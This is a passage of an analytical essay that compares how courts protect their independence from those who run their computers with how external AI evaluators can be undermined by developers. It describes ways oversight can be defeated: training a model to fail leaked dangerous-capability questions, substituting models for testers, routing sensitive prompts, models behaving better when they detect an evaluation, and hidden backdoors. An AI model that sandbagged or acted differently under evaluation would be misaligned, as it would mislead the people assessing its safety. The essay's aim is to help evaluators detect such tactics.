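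Logs can work for or against the overseer. They can show a judge which files an administrator opened, but they can also let others monitor what the judge opened and when. Under the Schleswig-Holstein bill, the justice ministry would learn of an administrator's access first, so a judge would depend on one part of the executive to hear about snooping by another.

Bremen, which also uses Dataport, gave its commission direct access to these records in its *Gesetz über den Einsatz der Informations- und Kommunikationstechnik bei Gerichten und Staatsanwaltschaften* (Gesetzblatt der Freien Hansestadt Bremen, 2022). Access by outside administrators must leave a tamper-proof record unless the person entitled to the data has expressly agreed to the access. The commission can ask to see these records and the list of people who hold administrator accounts, and it can inspect without needing grounds for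 suspicion. Its two judges have two votes each, while a prosecutor and a Rechtspfleger have one each, so the judges can outvote the others four to two. The finance and justice departments send advisers who cannot vote.

Anyone in Bremen who wants to look at protected data without one of the permissions in the act needs the commission's advance approval for that particular case. In an emergency they may look first but must report it immediately. The exceptions are wide, however, because the technical needs of running the system count as a permission. An administrator repairing a server does not have to ask, and the commission must rely on the log to find out whether the repair was genuine. If the commission finds a serious breach, it can object, and the justice department must respond appropriately, but the commission cannot punish anyone. The act gives Bremen's government four years, until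 late December 2026, to review how the law has worked.

Similar arrangements exist elsewhere in Germany. Bavaria's justice ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz) has given court data processing to a data centre of the state tax office and to private companies, with an IT council to protect judicial independence. According to a bill before Thuringia's state parliament (Thüringer Landtag), the public sector could not offer technicians market terms. Small AI evaluators face the same difficulty and often use someone else's systems because they cannot afford to build their own.

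### The Senate committee on the CIA's computers

In Hesse, nobody showed that an administrator had read a judge's draft. A US Senate committee overseeing the CIA had a different experience between 2009 and 2014. No judge ruled on the resulting dispute, and the facts come mainly from a senator's speech and the CIA's own inspector general.

In 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents in a building the agency had leased in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, and Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, agreed that the committee would have its own network drive, walled off from the CIA's networks. At the CIA, only IT staff could access the drive, and they could not share what they saw with colleagues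 without the committee's permission. These terms closely resemble the ban on sharing documents that reassured the German judges.

Feinstein told the Senate on 11 March 2014 that committee staff had noticed in 2010 that documents they could previously read were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and roughly 50 more in May. By her account, the agency first denied the removals, then blamed contractors, then said that the White House had ordered them, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised in May 2010 and promised that it would not happen again.

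In January 2014 John Brennan, the CIA's director, told the committee's leaders that agency personnel had searched the committee's side of the network. The CIA suspected that committee staff had obtained an internal review of the interrogation programme that the agency had not meant to hand over. Feinstein said her staff had found the review with the search tool the CIA had provided.

The CIA's inspector general reported in a July 2014 public summary that five agency employees (two lawyers and three IT specialists) had improperly entered the committee staff's shared drive or caused others to do so. The agency's security office had also searched staff e-mails on the system by keyword and read some of them. The CIA had reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, but the inspector general found no factual basis for that report. Brennan apologised. An accountability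 board he had appointed later recommended no discipline, partly because the CIA and the committee had never agreed on clear rules for the network.

The committee was still able to finish its work and publish a highly critical summary in December 2014 because it had powers and political standing of its own. A small evaluator in the same position might have lost its next contract. The committee learned of the search only because the CIA's director disclosed it. It had no independent log that would have revealed the search on the day it happened. The 2009 terms had limited what the IT staff could do with their access, but the agency under investigation employed them, and three of them took part in the search.

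### Court servers in Europe today

European judges are raising the same issue again. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), whose members are national bodies that represent or help run the courts, contributed to the European Commission's 2026 report on the rule of law. The executive pays for digitalisation, and the councils said that this leaves judges out of designing systems and deciding where to store judicial data. They also saw too few guarantees that the executive could not access the data. Several countries had proposals to move servers from the judiciary to new state institutions.

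In Portugal, the vice-president of the Superior Council of the Judiciary publicly called it "constitutionally illegitimate" for the government to dominate the courts' computer system through an institute that the justice ministry supervises.

The ENCJ names no case in which a ministry read a judge's files, and its member councils have an interest in controlling the servers themselves. In the network's early 2025 survey of 19,136 judges, few reported inappropriate pressure to influence a decision. The ENCJ's evidence therefore concerns a growing ability to interfere. Where a server is moving anyway, judges have a practical reason to raise the issue now, because access rules are easier to write into a new system than to add to an old one.

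### The mutual privacy problem

For AI evaluators, the conflict arises because both sides have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define it using sets, with M as the developer and E as the evaluator.

- I_M and I_E are what each of them knows.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator. P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer.
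- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator requires for the evaluation. R_M is the part of I_E that the developer requires.

A privacy problem exists if the evaluator requires something the developer wants to keep private (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), or if the developer requires something the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the privacy problem is mutual.

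Suppose an evaluator wants to study a model's internal activity while the model answers questions about computer attacks. The developer wants to keep the internals secret because they might help someone reconstruct the model, so P_M and R_E overlap. The developer also wants to read the evaluator's queries to check that nobody is trying to steal the model, but the evaluator wants to keep them secret, so P_E and R_M overlap too.

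For Bucknall and colleagues, information includes facts, knowledge of how the other side works, access to models and datasets, and assurances. The information an evaluator requires may therefore include an assurance that nobody read its questions. Even asking for this assurance can create a new conflict if the developer regards its internal access records as confidential.

The definition doesn't include a way to settle such a conflict, and it treats both sides' secrets alike. Anyone assessing independence has to decide how much each side's secrecy matters. The risk of theft justifies guarding the model weights, but not reading an evaluator's notes. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing and proposed methods for secure evaluation rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

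### What leaks through a developer's interface

A developer can record whatever an evaluator sends through its interface, which puts three kinds of information at risk.

The first is the test questions. If they get into the training data, the model may learn the answers, and a high score no longer shows that it can solve new problems of the same kind. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example if a company collects logs for later training and they include the evaluator's questions. In tests of national security risks, the questions themselves may also contain dangerous information.

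The second is the evaluator's methods. A developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers can train a model to score well without making it safer. Bucknall and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

The interface also reveals the direction of an inquiry. If an evaluator spends Monday on general chemistry and then sends 3,000 variations of one question about a single toxic gas, a developer watching the traffic can guess by Tuesday what the evaluator has found. The developer could then fix the problem or merely patch the model against those particular questions. Even without the contents of the queries, their times and volume may be enough to show when the evaluator became interested, much as a list of a judge's telephone calls might.

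Some test designers already hold questions back for this reason. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles for testing reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version, and the fully secret questions were kept off the company's interface. This is significant by the standard of Germany's Constitutional Court, because the designers avoided using the available interface for their best questions when someone else might record them. In the Hesse case, the court saw no reasonable cause for a judge to avoid the available equipment in this way.

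### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A developer that has paid for a test may not need to intercept it. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch had kept most of the problems unpublished so that models could not learn them in advance. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

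In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems that it would give OpenAI without the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

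No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and a developer can have good reasons to pay for a hard test, such as measuring its own progress. But readers who saw the 25% score could not tell how secret the test had been. OpenAI could read the problems because it owned them, so someone checking independence in December 2024 would have needed to see the contract as well as the network settings.

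### How much a leak can change a score

A model that would correctly answer 40% of the 500 questions on a secret test would score 52% if 100 of the questions had leaked and it answered all of those correctly. If the leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest, the model still gets 40% of the other 400 right, or 160, which brings its total to 260 instead of 200.

If s is the true score and f is the fraction of questions that have leaked, the reported score is s + f(1 − s). Here s is 0.4 and f is 0.2, so the reported score is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Weak models gain the most from a leak because they have the most wrong answers to replace.

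On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer may prefer a low score. If it trains the model to fail or refuse the 100 leaked questions, the model gets 160 out of 500, and the reported score falls to 32%. If extra safeguards apply from 35% upwards, the model fails to trigger them when it should have. An assessor who looks only for suspiciously good results would miss this.

Evaluators can check for leaks by keeping some questions in reserve and comparing scores on them with scores on the main test, but this takes many questions. With 100 unsent questions in reserve, a gap of 12 points or more would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 50, the size of Epoch's extra set, it would arise about 10% of the time, too often to support an accusation. The reserve also stops being secret once the evaluator sends it through the developer's interface, so the evaluator needs a new one after each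 comparison.

### Running the check

The check starts with a list of the overseer's files and the places where each exists in readable form. For an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers, the list might look like this.

| Material | Does it reach the developer's servers? | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions already sent | Yes | Train the model on them, or patch it against them |
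| Questions in reserve | No, if the evaluator stores them elsewhere | Spoil the comparison that would reveal a leak |
| The model's answers | Yes | Prepare a rebuttal |
| Scoring rules | Only if the developer runs the scoring | Train the model to suit the measure |
| Times and order of queries | Yes | Work out what the evaluator suspects |
| Notes and draft findings | Only if staff work on the developer's network | Apply pressure before publication |

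The most sensitive rows are often the easiest to protect. An evaluator can write its report on its own computers even if it has to send its questions to someone else's. It should check who owns its cloud storage, though, because an evaluator that tests a Google model and keeps its notes in Google's cloud loses much of that protection.

The next step is to check who holds the encryption keys. A key turns a scrambled file back into readable text, so whoever has it can read the file. Evaluators can hold the keys to their own stored files. They generally cannot do the same for questions sent to a hosted model, because the developer's server has to unscramble a question before the model can process it. Encrypting all traffic therefore protects the questions from strangers on the internet, but not from the developer. Secure enclaves, hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner, could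 hide the questions from the developer too.

The next step is to find out who appoints, pays and can dismiss the administrators. Job titles and organisation charts are a poor guide. When Thuringia planned to place an IT office for the courts at its highest ordinary court, the Thüringer Verwaltungsrichterverein, an association of administrative judges, objected that the placement meant little unless the courts could give the office instructions. An AI assessor should ask for the names or roles of everyone with administrator rights over the evaluator's traffic, including contractors, and whether any of them also work on the model under test.

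Finally, the evaluator needs to know who can see the logs. A log of the developer's own access to the evaluator's traffic is most useful when the developer cannot edit it and the evaluator can read it without asking. Bremen's commission comes close to this for courts. An evaluator could ask for a copy of each entry to go automatically to an outside party, with a notice whenever someone opens its questions. The evaluator also needs to know how long the developer keeps the questions and whether they can enter a training set. A promise to delete them after 30 days offers little protection if someone has already copied them.

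The assessor can then grade the findings. The best result is that nobody on the developer's side can read the material. Access is tolerable if the people who have it are few, have a stated reason, and leave a record that the evaluator sees. A contractual ban on reading, with no way to verify it, is roughly what the Senate committee had. If the developer will not say who has administrator rights, the assessor should assume that its staff can read everything, including any question already sent.

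## Checking who chooses what the overseer sees

An overseer that keeps its files secret can still reach the wrong result if someone else decides what it sees. In court, the choice that matters most is which judge hears a case. Suppose a court has ten judges, and seven of them would rule for the government in a tax dispute. If the judge is drawn at random, the government has a 70% chance of winning. An official who picks the judge can raise that to 100% without speaking to anyone on the court. The chosen judge may decide the case honestly, and an appeal court that reads the judgment will see nothing unusual, because the interference took place before the judge opened the file.

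Many countries try to prevent this by assigning cases according to a fixed rule or by lot. A lottery takes the choice away from ministers and court presidents, but somebody still has to write the software, enter the judges' details and decide when a draw needs repeating.

### Poland's lottery for judges

In July 2017 Poland's parliament made a random draw the normal way to assign cases to judges, except for urgent matters handled by judges on call. The justice ministry built the software for the draw, SLPS (System Losowego Przydziału Spraw, or random case allocation system), which courts have used since 2018. The justice minister was also the prosecutor general at the time, so the head of the prosecution service ran the system that chose judges for criminal trials.

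Court staff enter each case under a category, and the program works out which judges can take part in the draw. Under the rules in the Polish Ministry of Justice's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej v111* (2021), it excludes any judge whose allocation indicator, which sets the judge's share of new cases, is zero for that category. It also excludes certain seconded judges once they have received their required number of cases. A random number generator then picks a lead judge from those who remain.

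The result therefore depends on the list of candidates as well as on the random number. If someone could set the indicators of nine of ten judges to zero, even a flawless generator would pick the tenth every time. Dariusz Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that court staff do some of the work of maintaining these settings by hand and that the ministry cannot automate all of it.

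Campaigners first asked for the case allocation algorithm in 2017, while the ministry was still testing the system. Joanna Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* describes the dispute that followed. A Warsaw court ruled in 2018 that the algorithm was not public information, and the Supreme Administrative Court reversed this in 2021. It reasoned that the algorithm is a series of steps that leads to the appointment of a particular judge, and that the public still has an interest in those steps when a computer carries them out. It did not decide whether the source code was also public information.

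The Polish Ministry of Justice described the algorithm that October in *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2021), and described a later version in the 44-page *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025). The ministry has kept the source code secret. When Citizens Network Watchdog Poland requested the code, the ministry replied that it was not public information, according to the group's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*.

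Publishing the code would help, but it would not prove that a draw was fair. Jan Żankowski, an engineer whom Moje Państwo consulted, pointed out that the ministry's computer might run a slightly altered version, or that someone might repeat a draw until the right judge came up. With 20 judges in the draw, secretly running it ten times raises a person's chance of getting the judge they want from 5% to 40%. Żankowski wanted the ministry to publish the inputs, such as the list of judges and their indicators, and to take its random numbers from a public source, such as that day's lottery results. Anyone could then repeat the draw and check that it produced the same judge.

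### Errors, suspicions and a new rule

The state audit office, NIK, examined Polish court IT projects for the years 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the ministry had not achieved its aim of assigning cases randomly and evenly, because what it had built had shortcomings and some functions were not yet running. Dariusz Mazur also told parliament that errors in the system's first year had seriously affected how cases were assigned. He has a political reason to say so, because his government opposes the one that introduced SLPS, but his account fits the auditors' findings.

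Mazur listed nine further faults found since December 2023 and called none of them critical. In June 2024, for instance, an update wrongly left out absent judges when the system reassigned another judge's cases. The ministry noticed within three days and warned the courts, and the repair took about a month. Another fault let a user cut a three-judge panel to one judge by following a particular sequence of steps. The contractor found it during testing, and the ministry recorded no court where it had happened. The ministry ordered a security audit of the system's source code and configuration, which was due to end on 10 January 2026.

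These malfunctions and weaknesses do not identify a case that anyone steered. The Eticas Foundation reported that nobody had tested the system's randomness quantitatively and that the suspicion of bias rested on qualitative evidence. Outsiders can run such a test without the source code. *Assessing randomness in case assignment* proposes a statistical model for this and applies it to Brazil's Supreme Court, whose assignment software is also closed.

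A statistical test is good at detecting a lottery that constantly favours the same people, but it is likely to miss a few fixed cases. If a court divides 2,000 cases among 20 judges by simple lot, each gets about 100, and chance alone typically moves a judge's total up or down by about ten, so five steered political cases would not stand out. They would be even harder to detect in a system that evens out workloads, because the favoured judge would get fewer ordinary cases to compensate.

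In autumn 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, changed the rules for three-judge panels. SLPS had drawn all three members, and 300Polityka (2025) reported Żurek's complaint that this put judges on several panels at once and had them running between hearings. SLPS now needs to draw only the lead judge. The court's president can set rules for choosing the other two, after an internal body called the college gives its opinion. Żurek also alleged that one person in the ministry had been able to steer the draw, a serious claim about the ability to interfere but not evidence that someone fixed a case.

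An opponent who says he oversaw the introduction of SLPS argued in Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025) that the change lets court presidents loyal to the government hand-pick panels for political cases. The Polish Ministry of Justice answers in a 2026 presentation that presidents must use open rules that treat all judges alike, such as taking names from an alphabetical list as cases arrive. This leaves a president less room to choose, but it makes the result predictable, so a clerk who knows which judge comes next can time a case's registration to steer it to that judge. The ministry also reports almost no complaints "after a year", although the rule was then less than a year old.

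On 12 November 2025 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal held parts of the amending regulation unlawful (*The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules*, 2025). The tribunal objected that the regulation let the heads of court divisions designate judges where the statute requires a draw, and let court presidents change panels more freely than the statute allows. It also found that the ministry had rewritten some provisions after consulting the National Council of the Judiciary. The ruling has limited authority because the EU's Court of Justice found that politicised appointments meant the tribunal was not itself independent, as TribLive reported. But anyone can check the argument about the draw by comparing the regulation with the statute.

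### When the interference comes before the draw

A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge SLPS had picked was part of an independent court. The court's college had released another judge from cases she already had, and SLPS then drew a replacement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* explains that the referring court thought the release broke national rules. The referring court also objected that a minister had developed the system and that neither judges nor parties could inspect the code. According to the questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* (2025), the judge also had no way to challenge the reassignment in court.

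In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, accepted random assignment if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. But he thought EU law does not allow a college to take cases from a judge before the draw when the law sets no criteria for removing them and does not require reasons.

According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the Court of Justice ruled on 15 October 2026 that the newly drawn court counts as independent where the first judge had asked to be released, even if no remedy exists specifically for challenging the reassignment. The Court also said that SLPS should work under transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

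This is a milder result than in the EU's data protection cases, where a mere risk of influence was enough. It resembles the part of the Austrian judgment that let a ministry supply equipment as long as doing so gave it no control. A strong objection to any such compromise, which EU Law Radar raised before the ruling, is that a party who cannot see the code cannot show that a draw was unfair. EU Law Radar also warned that a random draw can "launder" an improper removal, because the outcome looks like chance. An assessor who checks only the draw would miss the improper removal.

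### Hungary and Bulgaria

From 2012, a transitional constitutional rule in Hungary openly gave one official, the president of the National Office for the Judiciary, the power to send any case to another court of the same level until workloads were balanced. Parliament elected this official. The Budapest courts had heavy workloads, but the rule did not specify which cases should move or to which courts.

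In January 2012 the company Miracle Europe sued a university over a construction project. On 16 February the president assigned the case to a court in Zalaegerszeg, in western Hungary, according to the statement of facts in *Miracle Europe Kft v. Hungary* (European Court of Human Rights, 2015). A decision made the same day moved a criminal copyright case from Budapest to Balassagyarmat. Some of the defendants in that case challenged the transfer power before the Hungarian Constitutional Court (2013), which held it unconstitutional that December, after Parliament had already abolished it.

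In *Case of Miracle Europe Kft v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a tribunal established by law, mainly because the law did not limit the official's discretion with clear criteria. The company did not have to show that the Zalaegerszeg judges were biased or that the official wanted the university to win. The judgment establishes that the procedure was unlawful, but any motive behind the transfer remains a suspicion.

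The European Commission (2024) has since found that case allocation at Hungary's supreme court had become more transparent, but it was still concerned about the lower courts. A June 2025 justice reform amended 28 acts without addressing that concern, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2026). The supreme court publishes its allocation rules (Curia of Hungary, 2026), which include twelve sets of amendments since January 2023, so a party needs to know which version applied on the day its case arrived.

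Many Bulgarian courts assigned cases with a program called LawChoice. After allegations in 2014 that someone had manipulated case assignment at the Sofia City Court, technical checks found that people could manipulate the program. This finding did not show who had abused it or in which cases. The country's judicial council introduced a centralised system in October 2015. The problem arose even though no ministry ran the assignment. Moving assignment software into the courts, or to a judicial council that politicians may have captured, does not settle who can change the result.

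### What the evaluator receives

An AI developer has a similar power when it supplies a model for testing. It can give the evaluator different weights from those users will get, which is one form of model substitution. Another is to supply the same weights with different instructions, stricter safety filters or less time to reason, any of which may change a test score.

Bucknall and colleagues explain that a developer might be tempted to give evaluators a different version of a model from the one it sells, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an evaluation. But a difference can also be legitimate. For example, an evaluator may need a version without safeguards, which users should not get. However deeply the evaluator is allowed to inspect the model, it needs an accurate label saying which version it has received.

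The best-known public dispute over who chooses what an evaluator sees concerns LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a score that put it second in LMArena's ranking. Meta said in its announcement that the score came from an "experimental" chat version optimised for conversation. Users noticed that the downloadable version wrote differently. TechCrunch reported that month that LMArena had since ranked the downloadable version 32nd.

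LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was customised to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for others to examine, added the downloadable version to the site, and said it was updating its policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations. Meta denied having trained its models on test sets. Meta had mentioned the special version, so the substitution was not secret, but many readers of the ranking would have thought the score described the model they could download.

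A developer can also pick the most favourable of several honest scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena denied that such testing was unfair. If all 27 variants were equally good and each measured score had a typical random error of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even though the evaluator had tested every variant correctly. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tried and who chose the one in the report.

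### Comparing two sources of answers

An evaluator can look for substitution by sending the same prompts through the account the developer set up for the evaluation and through a set of ordinary customer accounts. If the weights are public, the evaluator can use a copy of the model on its own computers instead of the customer accounts. If both sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings, they should follow the same pattern, though they will rarely match word for word because language models usually generate text partly at random.

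Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a formal statistical test. It starts with a measure of how similar two answers are, which one can write as k(a, b). With X for the answers from the company's interface and Y for the answers from the reference copy, the test calculates

D = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y.

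Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between answers from the same source and 0.5 between answers from different sources. D is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both sources run the same model, D should be close to zero. To check whether 0.2 could be chance, the evaluator can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. If random groups almost never produce a D as large as 0.2, the sources probably differ.

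Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for example by compressing the weights or retraining them. Its median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

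This was a large share, but the test detects a difference without identifying its cause, so it does not show that the eleven services deceived their customers. A company may compress a model to save money, set it up incorrectly or add a hidden watermark to its text.

A provider that expects a test can make a substituted model harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined providers that compress a model, send only some requests to a substitute, or recognise test questions and answer those with the genuine model. Methods that used only the text of the answers struggled to detect subtle or adaptive substitutions. Output probabilities gave stronger evidence, but companies often do not provide them.

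Later methods try to make the tests cheaper or harder to recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service's answer to a prompt with several answers from a genuine local copy of the model. They score each answer and look at where the service's answer ranks. With nine local answers, a genuine service's answer should take each of the ten ranks about equally often. Ranks clustered at one end suggest a different model. The queries can look like ordinary use, so a provider has difficulty singling them out.

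*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks its probability. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works well for noticing that a model has changed since an earlier check, provided that the company reveals the probabilities, but it cannot show that the model was the right one at that earlier check.

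### How many queries a comparison needs

General tests of this kind may pick up a harmless difference in style. A safety evaluator will often care more about one particular rate, such as how often the model gives harmful answers. Suppose the evaluator's account produces harmful answers to 2% of a set of prompts, while ordinary accounts produce them 5% of the time. The number of queries that each group needs is approximately

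n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the sum in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671, and the squared difference is 0.0009. The evaluator therefore needs about 585 queries per group, or 1,170 in total. It would expect around 12 harmful answers from its own account and 29 from the ordinary ones. With only 100 queries per group, it would expect two and five, and would detect the difference about one time in five at best.

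The number rises steeply as the rates get closer or the harmful answers get rarer.

| Harmful answers in the two groups | Queries needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | about 36 |
| 2% and 5% | about 585 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.5% | about 6,100 |

Mixing the models makes the substitution even harder to detect. If the developer sends only a tenth of the evaluator's requests to the safer substitute, the evaluator measures a rate of 4.7% instead of 5% and needs around 80,000 queries per group to detect the difference. This is a good way for a company to hide that it sometimes uses a cheaper model to save money. It is less useful for misleading a safety evaluator, because the score barely changes. A developer could mislead the evaluator more effectively by recognising the most sensitive prompts and sending all of those to the substitute.

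The evaluator therefore has to keep the company from linking the ordinary accounts to the evaluator. These accounts should not share a payment card, network address or obvious pattern of use with the evaluation account. Both kinds of account should receive the same prompts at about the same times, because a company may update its model overnight or try out changes on some of its customers. The evaluator should also decide in advance which rate to compare, because comparing 20 rates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce about one false alarm on average even if the models were identical.

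### Inputs that nobody tries

A comparison can only reveal differences on the prompts the evaluator sends. If two models differ on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 585 prompts has a 94% chance of including none on which they differ. Sending more prompts makes detection more likely when differences are scattered at random, but it helps little if someone has hidden a difference so that it appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or a long code.

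Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a mathematical version of this problem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They described how to change a model so that it behaves differently when the input carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can query both the original and the altered model cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. A good result in a substitution test can therefore support the claim that two models behave alike on ordinary prompts, but not that they are the same model.

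The test also misses a model that recognises evaluations and behaves better during them. If both accounts reach that model and send it the same test-like prompts, it behaves equally well for both, and the comparison shows no difference.

### Before the model is public

All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. Before release, there are no ordinary accounts to compare against, and the developer usually holds the only copy of the weights. An evaluator can send the same prompts on Monday and Thursday to see whether the model has changed, but it cannot tell whether Monday's version is the one the public will get. Pre-deployment evaluations take place in this period, when their results could still affect the release.

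As a delayed check, the evaluator can save a set of prompts and answers during the evaluation, then repeat the prompts through ordinary accounts on release day, with the same settings as far as users can choose them. If the answers differ, the evaluator still has to find out why, since the model may have changed before release for innocent reasons. A large difference is a good reason to ask for an explanation and to warn readers that the evaluation results may not apply to the public model.

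Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which need not reveal how the model works. Evaluators could then compare the identifier in their report with the one that users see. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a developer could still attach the old identifier to a new model. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, would tie the identifier to one exact set of weights. The evaluator would still need proof, for example from a secure enclave, that the server was running those weights when it answered.

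Without such proof, an assessor has to rely on the developer's procedure for choosing a model, and the court cases suggest what to ask for. The contract should name the version and settings, or give criteria for choosing them, before the evaluation starts. If the developer changes anything during the evaluation, it should record the change and give the evaluator a reason. The evaluator should be free to tell readers which version it asked for and which it received. An evaluator that must accept whatever version the developer considers suitable is in much the same position as Miracle Europe in February 2012.

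## Checking who can delay or withdraw access

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes, relied on Microsoft software. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The United States never joined the court and denies that the court has authority over Americans or Israelis. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions against people who work for the court, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

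Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended in the sanctioned official's disconnection. That is consistent with the official losing his account while his colleagues kept theirs. It is less clear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators closed the account. Either way, US law generally forbids American companies to provide services to someone on the US sanctions list.

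A store of evidence is harder to replace than an e-mail account. Before Khan's e-mail trouble became public, Thorne (2025) had considered in *Artificial Sanctions* how sanctions could affect the court's digital evidence and AI tools. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. By September 2026 the court had decided to drop every IT system belonging to a company under US jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews.

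On 9 October 2026 the United States put sanctions on the court itself. Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) reports that these cut the court off from US dollars, financial services and technology companies, and that American businesses have six months to end their ties with it. The US Treasury published several exemptions the same day, including General License 14, which allows certain dealings with the court in telecommunications and business software, according to the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report, says the licence has no end date and lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software.

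The court can keep its American software for now, under a licence from a US government that has vowed to dismantle the court. The Treasury can withdraw the licence at any time. A State Department spokesperson explained that sanctions often include exemptions where these serve US economic and security interests, so the court has no assurance that its exemption will last if those interests change.

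### The power behind the supplier

In Hesse, the judges distrusted the agency that ran their network because it belonged to the executive. At the ICC, the pressure came from a government that could give orders to Microsoft, which had no comparable stake in the court's cases. A better contract could not have prevented this, because a company cannot promise a customer that it will break the law of its own country.

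Changing supplier may help less than expected. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, refused new contracts with the court because it feared US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), which cites the Russian news agency TASS. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court altogether. Both reports need caution because the court has issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, which gives Russian media a reason to dwell on its troubles. The Vedomosti report is also hard to reconcile with a US licence, issued two weeks later, that let such work continue.

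If the ProcoliX report is right, a European company complied before anyone had sanctioned it. The EU's judges worried about this kind of "prior compliance" in the data protection cases, but here it was the supplier that complied, and the overseer suffered the consequences.

Open-source software reduces the risk because the court can run it on its own machines, where no outside company can switch it off overnight. The court still needs an internet connection, spare parts and a bank to pay its staff. An assessor therefore has to find out not only who each supplier is, but also which government can give it orders and which customers or banks it could not operate without.

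The court's governing assembly of member states has called for the sanctions to end. Its officers described them as an attempt to impede the court's independent judicial work in the International Criminal Court's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*. Anderson (2026) reported in *US sanctions* that Benjamin Thorne, the legal scholar who wrote about the court's digital evidence, thinks the US administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot", a trial run for pressure on other bodies. Thorne is guessing about motives, but sanctions would work against any overseer that depends on American technology, including almost everyone who tests AI models.

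### How the British institute lost and regained early access

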